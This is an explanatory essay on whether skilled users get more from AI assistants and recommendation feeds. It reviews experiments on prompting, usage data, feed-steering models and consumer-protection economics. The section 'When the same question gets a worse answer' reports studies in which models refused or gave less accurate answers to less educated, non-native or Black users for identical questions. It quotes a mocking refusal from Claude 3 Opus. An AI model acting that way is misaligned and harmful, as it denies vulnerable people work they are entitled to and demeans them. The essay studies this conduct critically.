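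People using the plain DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity score, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was about the same, which suggests the extra words added description rather than padding.

The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Because the prompts were the same, the improvement of 0.0084 had to come from the model. The remaining 0.0079, about 49% of the gain, came from the different prompts people wrote when using the better model. When the researchers ran those prompts through DALL-E 2, they found no clear benefit, so the extra detail helped only where the model could use it.

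The even split is uncertain. Judging by the reported p-value, the margin of error on the prompts' contribution is about 0.007 either way, so changed prompts might account for very little of the gain or nearly all of it.

The formula also doesn't explain well why prompts mattered. Jahani and colleagues write that users put more effort into a better model, but their equation gives that result only while $\theta s$ is below about 2.7 times $k$. Ines is well above that level, so in the table she works less with the better model. Rob works slightly harder, but about 96% of his improvement comes from the model. In the experiment, people instead wrote more and gained from it. A likely reason for the difference is that the formula treats skill as fixed, whereas people using DALL-E 3 could see what it could do with detail and learned to supply more.

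The formula fits the findings on inequality better. The paper's regression implies that the weakest performers gained roughly twice as much from DALL-E 3 as the strongest. This assumes the skill scale runs to 100, the only reading that fits the average gains. The researchers had also expected skilled people to gain more from changing their prompts, but found no clear difference.

In the experiment, having GPT-4 rewrite prompts automatically erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. Rewriting would let someone like Rob type two words and leave the rest to software, but GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed what the person had meant. It received only the prompt, with no information about the target picture, so a system that asked the person a question might have done better. Copying a specific picture is also a harsh test. Someone who only wants a nice picture of a dog might like the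 extra detail.

Image models have changed a great deal since 2023, and the experiment covered a single upgrade, so the 49% shouldn't be applied to current assistants. But anyone who has saved people's prompts and can run two models can still use the replay method.

### Practice and knowledge of the subject

More recent evidence comes from company data, which covers far more people but without random assignment. In a March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February to compare Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic also compared users doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap fell to about 3 points. It was 4 points with further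 controls for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

This could mean that people learn by using Claude. Longer-standing users went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a task and accept the result. But Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been different from the start, and that people who got little out of Claude may have stopped using it.

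Dropouts alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 50%, and nobody improves. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the people who remain succeed 63% of the time, compared with 60% for newcomers. That 3-point difference would look like the effect of practice. Researchers could separate learning from dropping out by following the same people from their first week.

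Claude also judged, from the transcript alone, whether each conversation had succeeded. A conversation that left the user satisfied with a wrong answer could easily count as a success.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a larger gap between novices and people who know more about their subject. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Claude rated how well each person seemed to understand the task. Novices succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

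Expertise in this study means knowing the problem well and has little to do with programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script must enforce. People outside software jobs did nearly as well as people in them, with verified success in 26% of sessions versus 30%. If that carries over to other uses, Rob may benefit less from a course in writing prompts than from knowing what a good answer looks like. Without that knowledge, he may not notice when a reply about his pension assumes the wrong retirement age.

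However, the ratings of expertise and success rely partly on similar evidence. Claude counted asking for checks as evidence of expertise and passing tests as evidence of success, so a person who asks for tests can score higher on both. Partial success depends less on such evidence, and there is still a gap, with novices at 77% and people rated intermediate or better at 91% to 92%.

### Whether better prompts bring better replies

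In work published in January, Anthropic (2026) had Claude estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. The average levels for prompts and replies were strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. Anthropic took this to suggest that how people prompt determines how effective Claude can be.

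The figures can't establish that a person gets a more sophisticated reply by writing a more sophisticated prompt, because they compare places, and places differ in what their residents ask about. In the same data, software requests and their replies both averaged 13.8 years of education, while everyday personal requests and their replies both averaged a little over 9. Suppose that rewording a request never changes the level of the reply. A state where software makes up 70% of these two kinds of request would still average about 12.4 years for both prompts and replies, and a state where it makes up 30% would average about 10.6. Across fifty such states, the correlation between prompt and reply levels would be close to perfect, even though rewording had no effect.

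A sophisticated reply isn't necessarily a better one, either. If Rob asks a simple question about his rent, an answer he needs a degree to understand would serve him worse than a plain one. By Anthropic's own measure of success, more sophisticated prompts didn't consistently go with better results. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had less successful conversations, perhaps because their residents attempted harder tasks. US states with more sophisticated prompts had more successful conversations, but the relationship was no longer significant after controls.

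A later report from Anthropic, on usage in the spring of 2026, found a correlation of 0.87 across conversations between the education levels of prompts and replies, with replies averaging about one year above prompts. Data on conversations are closer to data on individuals than country averages are, but they still combine different subjects. Prompts that led to academic papers averaged more than 16 years of education, and those that led to recipes averaged fewer than 10.

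To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to send the same request in several versions. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) did this with writing requests that real users had made in Chinese. A language model translated each request into several English versions, ranging from very poor to excellent on separate four-point scales for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). The researchers sent 5,000 of these versions to 34 models that anyone can download, and another model graded the replies out of five.

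Replies tended to share the thin content and limited vocabulary of their prompts, but not the spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each extra point on a prompt scale was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 in the reply's grade, depending on the scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21. By that comparison, moving from the bottom to the top of the most influential scale would raise the grade about as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

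Some of this effect probably comes from lost information rather than poor English. At the lowest content level, the translating model had instructions to make ideas vague or off topic, but the grading model compared the reply with the full original request, so an assistant could lose marks for omitting details it never received. When Zhou, Lin and Jurgens compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better mechanics still went with better replies, but better grammar went with worse ones, which is hard to explain. The grades are also rough, since their correlation with human ratings was only 0.55, and the poor English came from a model imitating learners.

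The study covers only the assistant's first reply. A person can usually improve a weak reply by explaining further, but the researchers point out that this takes extra time and effort from people who were already at a disadvantage. Fluent writers mostly avoid this extra work of steering the assistant.

### When the same question gets a worse answer

Rob could learn to write a better request, but he could do much less about an assistant that gives him a worse answer than it gives others to the same request because of who he appears to be.

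Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether three models of the time (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3) answered some users less accurately than others. They placed short descriptions of users before identical multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers when the description was of a less educated person or a non-native English speaker than when there was no description. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. The pattern was weaker on science exam questions, where GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not significant.

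Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user. The other two models refused them less than 2% of the time. When the researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users, they found about 44% condescending or mocking. In one, the model wrote that the question seemed to be outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

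This is a different problem from skill, because the question was worded identically. In Jahani and colleagues' formula, it would mean that $\theta$ depends on who is asking. A replay experiment that sent everyone's prompts without personal details would miss it.

These three models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on current frontier models, so the results are best read as a record of how older models behaved. The descriptions were also partly caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that ChatGPT's memory could have a similar effect by carrying personal details from one conversation into the next. Someone who once mentioned leaving school at 15 might then unknowingly supply that detail with every question.

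*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), a partial follow-up on two small newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, shows that how a prompt conveys the user's identity can matter as much as the identity itself. The models were given passages to complete about race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, Singaporean or white. Others didn't state an identity but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English.

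Stating that the user was Black led to more refusals and to answers less like the Wikipedia text the passages came from. Writing in dialect almost eliminated refusals and brought answers slightly closer to the Wikipedia text, but it also made them more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models respond to explicit labels but not to other cues.

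The study used one fixed instruction for each dialect, so the results may partly reflect the wording of those instructions. It also didn't vary education, so it can't show whether newer models still give less educated people worse answers. It does show that an auditor who tests only explicit descriptions could misjudge how a model responds to people who never describe themselves.

### Social class and the use of assistants

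Most of this evidence is about single conversations, but people also differ in how often they use an assistant and what they ask it to do. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. Those on the top three rungs used chatbots more often than those on the bottom three. People on the middle and upper rungs used them more for work, study, writing and coding, while those on the lowest rungs used them more for entertainment, brainstorming and general knowledge.

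The participants also shared 6,482 of their past prompts. Prompts from people on the lowest rungs averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for those on the highest. Lower-rung users were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you", and their language was slightly more concrete. Bassignana and colleagues found no significant difference in vocabulary, though they speculate that people of higher status need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies.

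In the image experiment, the people who got better results wrote longer prompts. But prompt length is a poor measure of skill when people are doing different tasks, because asking for a capital city takes fewer words than asking for help with a letter, however skilled the writer. If length did measure skill across tasks, people on the lower rungs would be the more skilled users, since they write longer prompts.

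Differences in wording don't show who got better answers. The difference in how often people use assistants may matter more. If people learn by using assistants, those who use them least will fall further behind, but the data on long-standing Claude users can't establish that people learn this way.

A replay experiment could directly measure the gap in how well AI assistants serve more and less skilled users. Researchers could give people at every skill level the same tasks, such as disputing a bill or comparing two phone contracts, and time them. They could then run everyone's prompts through a weaker and a stronger model, with no personal details attached, to see how much the groups' results differed on each model and how far the stronger one narrowed the gap. Running the prompts again with different people's saved memories attached would show whether the assistant gave some people worse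 answers to the same prompts. Participants would also have to say what they had wanted, and someone who knew about bills and phone contracts would have to check the answers, because the people an assistant serves worst may be the least able to recognize a bad answer.

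## Finding out whose interests the system ends up serving

We can't tell who benefits from the app just from knowing that Ines can steer her feed and Rob mostly can't. Ines may work hard for a feed that is only slightly better than Rob's. The company may profit at the expense of both. A user who has never changed a setting may get the best feed because most other users share her tastes.

An investigator can test for each possible beneficiary separately, and several may gain at once.

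| Possible beneficiary | Evidence that the system serves them |
|---|---|
| Skilled users | Their feeds fit their considered interests better than those of people with the same tastes who don't steer, and the advantage shrinks when researchers disable the controls |
| Heavy users | Among people with the same tastes and skill, the fit improves with hours of use |
| People with common tastes | They get a better fit than people with rare tastes who have the same skill and make the same effort |
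| The company | Its profits rise, and it gains at users' expense if the same change worsens the fit |
| Advertisers | In a randomised test, adverts bring in more profit from extra sales than they cost |

### How one person's steering affects another

Feeds learn from everybody's behaviour, so people who use an app more have more influence on it. If a company gives every minute of viewing the same weight, someone who scrolls for two hours a day counts 12 times as much as someone who scrolls for ten minutes. The app may still serve heavy users badly. Some scroll for hours because they can't stop, and their unwanted viewing helps determine what the app offers everyone else.

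The effects of deliberate steering can spread to other users in the same way. In the example from Cen and colleagues, the horror lover ignores comedies she likes. If the service treats this as a lack of interest in comedies, it may show fewer of them to a newcomer who has the same tastes but doesn't steer.

People with rare tastes may have the strongest reason to distort their behaviour. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a system that first records what new users choose from a varied selection, then bases its recommendations on those choices. The system's goals match its users', but its designers assume that people consume what they like. Users with minority tastes then consume more of their group's content than they enjoy. They may also skip mainstream content they like, because choosing it would make them look like everyone else.

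This behaviour harms other members of the same group. In an invented example of how this could happen, folk fans naturally play six folk songs out of ten, while other people play three. The system draws the line between the two groups halfway, at 4.5. If most folk fans start playing nine to make their taste clear, the system learns that a typical folk fan plays nine and moves the line to six, so someone who still plays six becomes a borderline case.

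Nearly 60% of the TikTok users Haupt and colleagues surveyed said they actively curate their feeds. One respondent watches videos in the "correct" category to the end, even uninteresting ones, and skips videos in the "wrong" categories. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, so they may be unusually aware of algorithms. The figure also doesn't show that minorities curate their feeds more than other people.

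Getting a recommender to recognise a minority taste can also backfire. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) simulates people who like a minority topic and a mainstream topic equally. The recommender represents each person as a single point on a map of tastes, and that point can't be close to both topics. Over 99% of its recommendations to these people came from the minority topic, compared with about 45% if the recommendations had matched their true preferences. A folk fan who exaggerates that taste to get it noticed could end up with a feed of only folk.

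The same person might gain by exaggerating their differences from the majority as a viewer and playing them down as a creator. *Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) simulated a social network where about 90% of follows were between members of the same group, and many minority members' professional posts hardly ever reached the majority. Minority members who followed more majority users reached more of them, because the algorithm judged similarity partly by shared connections.

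### When the system misreads people

Noisy signals about what people want can alone make a small group lose out, even if nobody steers the system. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, isolates this effect in a model with two groups that each want one kind of content. The algorithm receives a noisy signal about each person, and its only goal is to pick what that person most probably wants.

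Suppose 20 users want folk and 80 want pop, and the app can't tell what 40% of each group wants. It can't distinguish those 8 folk fans from those 32 pop fans, so it plays pop to all 40. Although the app fails to identify the same proportion of each group, all 80 pop fans get what they want and only 12 of the 20 folk fans do.

Haupt calls noise symmetric when the errors about one group mirror the errors about the other. The paper claims that symmetric noise never lifts minority content above the minority's share of the population, and that it makes welfare more unequal. Both claims are too strong as general rules. Suppose the app reads each user's taste correctly 90% of the time. It labels 26 of its 100 users as folk fans, 18 of them correctly, so it does best to trust the label. Both groups then get what they want 90% of the time, and folk reaches 26% of users, although only 20% are folk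 fans. The minority still never does better than the majority under symmetric noise.

Even this equality disappears if the reading is right only 75% of the time. The app then labels 15 folk fans and 20 pop fans as folk fans, so it does best to ignore the label and play pop to everyone, which means only the pop fans get the music they like.

With bell-shaped noise, the folk fans lose out gradually. Let $\alpha$ be their share of users, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the noise, measured against the distance between the two groups' average signals. The shares of each group that get what they want are

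$$u_{\text{folk}} = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{2\kappa} - \kappa\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right), \qquad u_{\text{pop}} = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{2\kappa} + \kappa\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The formula printed in the paper wrongly halves the logarithmic term.) With 20% folk fans, the results are as follows.

| Noise $\kappa$ | Folk fans who get folk | Pop fans who get pop |
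|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% |
| 1 | 19% | 97% |

The pop fans hardly notice the noise, because the app falls back on pop whenever it is unsure.

A minority can do better than the majority if its signals are clearer. Suppose the app narrows its likely folk fans down to 39 people, including all 20 real ones. It plays folk to all 39, so every folk fan gets folk and 19 pop fans don't get pop. Haupt treats noise as given, but a minority might reduce it by giving clear, explicit signals. The folk fans would then have to do work that most pop fans can skip. Similarly, in Shirali's model, a group with enough weight gets the default it wants without refusing anything.

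### Steering on behalf of others

People sometimes steer recommender systems for someone else's benefit. Of 100 users surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 had engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

The paper models a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns of taste in its data. Suppose 100 people each give a popular book a score of 1, and nine others do the same for a niche book. In this example, each pattern's strength (its singular value) is the square root of the number of fans, so the strengths are 10 and 3. If the system discards anything weaker than 4, it loses the niche pattern and recommends the popular book to everyone.

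Suppose 50 fans of the popular book give the niche book 0.9. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 4.8, so the system keeps it and the nine readers get their book. Those 50 fans still get the popular book, which they scored higher. But if all 100 fans do the same, the weaker pattern's strength falls to 2.2, because the ratings barely distinguish the two tastes, and the nine readers lose their book again.

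Under the conditions the paper sets out, helpers put in effort without improving their own recommendations. Fans of the chosen item gain, but minority users with other tastes don't. A company that values engagement also gains, because the helpers interact more, even if they mean it as a protest.

The researchers also simulated a campaign with real records from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a language model to pick two books for each reader from four options, two of which the reader had chosen. Without a campaign, at least one pick was right for 98.8% of readers, compared with 83% for guessing. This average hid poor results for ten lesser-known authors. When the alternatives were by popular authors, the model recommended the lesser-known author's book to between 7% and 58% of the readers who wanted it, depending on the author.

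After the simulated campaign, those figures rose to between 90% and 100%, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the simulation assumed that 80% of readers of the most popular books took part, which few real campaigns could achieve. Each author also had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test.

### Whether skilled users protect the rest or live off them

Economists have long studied markets in which some customers are more careful than others. In some of their models, the careful customers protect the careless ones, and in others they benefit at the careless customers' expense.

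Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, give the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Naive guests book without thinking about extras such as parking and phone calls, then spend $20 on them. Assuming the extras cost the hotel nothing, competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A sophisticated guest pays the $80 and avoids the extras, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10.

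A rival could offer a $100 room with free extras and warn people about the trick. But guests who understood the warning would do better to take the $80 room and avoid its extras, at a total cost of $90. Companies have no reason to educate customers because doing so makes those customers less profitable, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing."

Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, shows how much depends on the details. In a version where careful customers avoid the extras at no cost, the price is

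$$P = C - (1-\sigma)R,$$

where $C$ is the cost of the room, $R$ is what a naive guest spends on extras and $\sigma$ is the share of careful guests. If half the guests are careful, they pay $90 and the naive guests pay $110 in total. Both groups pay more as the share of careful guests rises, because fewer naive guests remain to subsidise the room.

Careful customers protect the others when everyone must be offered the same deal. If enough guests check the minibar prices before they book, the hotel has a reason to keep them low, which also helps guests who never check. In one of Armstrong's examples, the price of an extra is 0.50 when nobody checks, 0.33 when half do, and zero, the cost of supplying it, when everyone does. This protection disappears if the hotel can offer careful and careless guests different deals.

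A free, personalised feed has features of both kinds of market. Everyone gets the same app, menus and ranking formula, so if enough people like Ines leave because of a bad formula, the company may fix it for Rob too. But each person gets a separate feed, so once Ines has cleared the betting clips from hers, she has less reason to leave, and the company can keep showing them to Rob. Controls that work well for skilled users could therefore reduce the pressure on the company to improve the feed for everyone else.

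Rob may also subsidise Ines, because the adverts he sees during his extra hours help to fund an app that both of them use for free. This is less certain than in the hotel example, because a hotel can pass on its extra revenue by cutting room prices, but an app that is already free can't easily get cheaper. Armstrong notes that companies may keep some of the profit in such cases, even in a competitive market. They might also spend it on improving the app. An outsider would need to know how much revenue each kind of user brings in, and how much each costs the company, to find out which happens.

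The curse of debiasing applies here only where steering reduces profits. A rival that taught Rob to press "Not interested" might make him happier with the app he already has. But if steering raises engagement, as it does for the horror lover, the company has a reason to teach users to steer.

### When a company profits from mistakes

A company may also gain by learning what people misjudge. Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023), in *Steering Fallible Consumers*, study an intermediary that chooses which product to show a buyer and earns a commission if the buyer accepts. They call this "steering", but "targeting" avoids confusion with steering by users.

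In their model, the buyer sees only $v + m$, where $v$ is the product's true value to the buyer and $m$ is the buyer's error in judging that value. Suppose a recipe box is worth 3 to Rob and he judges it correctly. A betting offer is worth −2 to him, but he overvalues it by 6, so it seems worth 4. A company that shows him whatever seems best to him will show him the betting offer.

How targeting affects buyers depends on what the company knows. If it has good information about what offers are truly worth to buyers ($v$), targeting helps them. If it has good information about their mistakes in judging that worth ($m$), they buy things they would otherwise have refused, which harms anyone whose refusals are usually right. Information about how attractive an offer looks ($v + m$) helps people whose purchases are good for them on average, provided prices stay fixed. If the company can also set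 the price, very accurate targeting based on mistakes always harms buyers.

The fixed-price results fit a free feed better, with views taking the place of purchases. But a company can still demand more of people's attention. If it showed more adverts to those who put up with them, the less favourable results might apply.

There is little direct evidence of which kind of targeting companies use. Heidhues and colleagues infer it partly from A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users. At the search engine Bing, moving information from an advert's text to its title raised annual revenue by more than $100 million. The product stayed the same, so Heidhues and colleagues argue that such a test reveals only people's mistakes. That seems too strong, since a clearer title might help people notice something they want. The researchers acknowledge that their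 conclusions about real companies are somewhat speculative.

Their model also explains why users' satisfaction can be misleading evidence of whose interests a system serves. Someone who takes targeted offers at face value will find them more appealing than random ones, even if the targeting is harmful. Rob could give the app four stars and refuse to turn off personalisation for the same reason he keeps watching betting clips.

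### What researchers have measured in different groups

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed evidence on differences between groups, but among people who write posts rather than those who read them. The study used 10,000 posts on X by 1,000 people who had reported their age, race, politics and other characteristics in a YouGov survey. Earlier studies usually had to guess such characteristics from people's posts or profiles.

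Three older language models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each picked ten posts from each batch of 100. The researchers gave the models six goals, such as finding informative or controversial posts. They also varied the information provided, from the text alone to the text with likes, follower counts and the author's characteristics. They ran each of the 90 combinations on the same 100 batches.

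When the models saw only the text, the share of posts by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. The share by authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. The share was 3.8 points higher for left-leaning authors and 2.6 points higher for right-leaning authors, but 4.9 points lower for centrists. For Black authors, it was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model.

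The models favored posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors but only 15% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24. This kind of skew explains part of the differences between groups. The typical difference shrank by about a third after the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features.

Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps, while adding the authors' characteristics changed little. Hiding people's age or race from a model therefore wouldn't make its choices neutral. The goal mattered more. The skew towards older authors reached 11.5 points when the researchers asked for controversial posts, but reversed slightly when they asked for popular ones.

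The sample was older and more centrist than X's users, and the models chose from fixed batches without personalisation. Pagan and colleagues measured who gets seen, which is weak evidence of how well the system serves readers of any age. Still, the results show that a group can gain from a system without knowing how to steer it. People over 65 tend to know least about algorithms in surveys, but they did well here as authors.

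None of these studies, nor the music-player experiment or the TikTok audits, measured whether people who are better at steering end up with a system that serves them better. The Goodreads simulation identified readers with rare tastes but didn't measure how skilled they were. Anthropic's data on expertise and success come closer, but a completed task may not be what someone would want on reflection.

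Comparing Ines's feed with Rob's wouldn't fully close this gap, because her steering may have changed his feed too. To measure both effects, researchers could give better controls to everyone in some communities and to nobody in others, then compare how well the app serves people in each group who never touch the controls.

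## Deciding who should bear the cost of steering

The company put a button for managing the feed in a menu and left Rob to find and press it, though nobody had asked whether he wanted that work. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that leaving a loss where it falls, as the company did here, is a decision too. If the victim of a car crash has to pay for the damage, that is because the state has given the driver a right not to. When the law doesn't choose between conflicting interests, the stronger or shrewder side wins.

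The developer could do the work instead, or a third party such as a school, a regulator or a maker of independent tools. One party could also do the work while another pays for it.

### The least-cost avoider

For problems like accidents and pollution, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. If it is unclear whether avoiding the harm is worth the expense, the cost should go to whoever is best placed to judge. If it is unclear who the least-cost avoider is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily get that party to act.

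The best cost avoider need not be at fault. The Federalist Society's *Best cost avoider* gives the example of a factory that pollutes the air around a household. If moving the household is the cheapest solution, the household is the best cost avoider, even though it did no harm.

So the principle sometimes assigns the work to developers and sometimes to users. A developer can move a hard-to-find button once and save millions of people from hunting for it. But if Rob has just lost interest in football, he can say so in five seconds, while the developer might need weeks of data to work it out.

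The rule for doubtful cases favours placing the cost on the developer first. Ten million users can't easily bargain with the developer, since each has too little at stake, but the developer can put a question on all their screens. If it has to bear the cost of a badly fitting feed, it has a reason to ask Rob about football whenever asking is cheaper than guessing. This argument works even if the developer doesn't know what people want.

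### Ten million hours a year

Suppose an app has 10 million users, and each spends five minutes a month steering it. Together they spend 10 million hours a year. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) values people's time at $27 an hour. At that rate, the users' effort costs $270 million a year. If a team of engineers could make that effort unnecessary for $20 million a year, the developer would be the least-cost avoider.

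But the comparison assumes that the developer's version works as well. Let $B$ be the yearly value to each person of a well-steered feed, compared with an untouched one. Let $t$ be the yearly cost of a person's time, $d$ the developer's cost per user, $s$ the share of people who steer, and $q$ the fraction of $B$ that the developer's version delivers. Replacing users' steering with the developer's version is then worthwhile if

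$$q > \frac{s(B-t)+d}{B}.$$

With $t = 27$, $d = 2$ and a hypothetical $B$ of $60, the developer's version needs to deliver 58% of the benefit if everyone would otherwise steer. It needs to deliver only 20% if three people in ten would steer, because the other seven currently get no benefit.

The developer could also improve the default and keep the controls. The next table shows the total yearly benefit, after costs, if the improved default delivers half the benefit of steering and people who steer reach the same result with the same effort whichever default they start from.

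| | Everyone is willing to steer | Three in ten are willing |
|---|---|---|
| Controls only | $330 million | $99 million |
| Better default only | $280 million | $280 million |
| Better default and controls | $310 million | $289 million |

A mediocre default wastes money if everyone is like Ines, but is very valuable if most people are like Rob. In the second case, a default that delivered just 5% of the benefit would roughly cover its cost, as long as people could still steer.

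The $270 million figure can mislead an investigator who looks only at time. If the company hid its controls so well that nobody used them, users would spend no time steering, and the app would appear to impose no burden.

### What one more step does

Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for excessive friction, such as having to make a long phone call to cancel a subscription that took one click to start. Companies sometimes profit from it. But some friction is useful, such as having to confirm that you want to delete a file. By this definition, a pop-up that interrupts Rob's scrolling might be useful friction, while a hidden "Not interested" button is probably sludge.

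Even a small amount of effort can have a large effect. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, studied a Massachusetts programme that gave poor residents free health insurance. Until 2010, the programme automatically enrolled approved applicants who didn't choose a plan. After that, they had to choose one by phone, by post or online. All the plans were still free, and everyone affected had already applied. New enrolment in this group fell by 33%, about the drop that earlier evidence suggests a $470 rise in the yearly premium would have caused.

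The people who dropped out were more likely to have very low incomes and live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. They were also younger and healthier, so the people a small hassle deters aren't always the old and ill. In other studies, lighter measures such as outreach and assistance raised insurance coverage by only one to four percentage points. If feeds work similarly, reminding Rob about the button will do much less than giving him a better default.

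Some economists defend hassle because it screens out people who value a benefit least. It did so in Massachusetts, where Shepard and Wagner estimate that those who dropped out valued insurance about 28% less. But they were much cheaper to insure, so excluding them brought no gain in the main analysis. The defence seems even weaker for a feed, because a company that has already built a better default can give it to one more person for almost nothing, whereas keeping someone out of an insurance scheme at least saves the cost of their treatment.

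Research on government services helps explain who gives up. In *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019) divide the burden of dealing with the state into learning about a service, complying with its demands, and coping with the stress or stigma. All three require planning, attention and self-control. Poverty, illness and ageing can weaken these abilities while making people more likely to need help, which the researchers call a catch-22. Their article is mainly theoretical, and adjusting a feed differs from applying for welfare. Still, a person who is exhausted or depressed may have the most to gain from a better feed and the least energy to fix it.

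In *Vulnerability to and acceptability of different types of sludge* (2025), a survey of 1,591 people in Ireland, respondents similarly said they were particularly vulnerable to outdated websites with broken links and to documents full of jargon, and a settings page can have both faults.

### Attention that people could use elsewhere

Protecting people from hidden problems can also help them compare products. *Browsing versus Studying* (Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi, 2021) models shoppers with limited attention. Each product has a headline price and a harder-to-see additional price, such as a fee in the small print. After seeing one company's headline price, a shopper can either study that company's additional price or browse by looking at a rival's headline price, but not both.

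Suppose a product costs $60 to supply and is worth $100 to every shopper. Without regulation, shoppers have to study a company's additional price before buying, because the company could otherwise add any fee it liked. They then have no attention left for rivals, so companies charge $100 in total. Now suppose the government caps the additional price at $20. Every company charges the full $20, but shoppers know it can't be higher, so they can compare companies without studying each one's fees. Competition pushes the headline price down to $40 and the total to $60. This happens even if companies were charging an additional price of only $10 before the cap.

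Capping the total price at $90 would make companies charge $90. Shoppers would still have to study the small print, because a low headline price could hide a high fee. Checking for a seal of approval is less of a burden than reading small print, but it also takes attention.

For feeds, the effort of steering might play the role of the additional price. If every video app had a visible "Not interested" button that reliably worked, Rob could use his attention to compare apps instead of studying their menus. The model doesn't fit feeds perfectly, because its companies sell identical products, whereas Rob's friends may all use the same app. A free app also can't easily lower its price, so it would have to compete on quality.

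Heidhues and colleagues found no direct evidence that people trade off studying against browsing in this way, but they cite a result from Massachusetts that fits the model. After the state's insurance exchange set minimum levels of coverage in 2010, customers became more sensitive to the financial differences between plans.

*Consumer Protection in Economies with Limited Attention* (Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi, 2025) extends the model to many markets. Suppose there are ten markets, and a shopper has enough attention to check three things. With no regulation, the shopper buys in three markets at monopoly prices. If the government regulates four, the shopper can buy in seven, still at monopoly prices. If it regulates seven, the shopper can buy in all ten. Regulating eight makes those eight competitive, and regulating nine makes all ten competitive. Protecting people in one market can therefore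 benefit them in another. If Rob no longer has to manage his feed, he might use the time to find a cheaper electricity contract, and a study of his feed would not measure that benefit.

### What users and third parties do better

Users have a great advantage in knowing things about themselves that nobody else does. In Trattner's example, only the reader knew that a friend's test results had been reassuring. Users can also change a feed without revealing why, and may have a stronger claim than anyone else to decide what goes in it. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. If so, a company that does all the steering has some influence over its users' characters.

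Third parties are useful where users lack knowledge and developers have the wrong motives. Schools can teach skills that apply across systems, such as judging the quality of an answer. No single developer has much reason to pay for such teaching. A regulator can impose the same rule on every company, so that none loses customers or revenue to rivals by going first. An independent company could rank posts without profiting from the time people spend on them. Economists imagined separating recommenders from shops in this way as early as 1997, and people now often call such independent services "middleware".

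But middleware also requires people to pick a good ranker. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested how well 284 people in the United States could do this. They chose from ranked lists of lotteries with prizes of up to $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant, while the other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the platform to provide. After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants could spend up to $1 to change their chances of getting either one for the last ten rounds.

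People adapted to the algorithms, picking the top lottery 45% of the time with the better algorithm and 21% of the time with the biased one. The bias cost a risk-neutral person roughly $0.57 a round. On average, people paid $0.14 for the better algorithm, but the amount was only weakly related to how much they stood to gain. Schleef concludes that offering a choice may not be enough to protect consumers.

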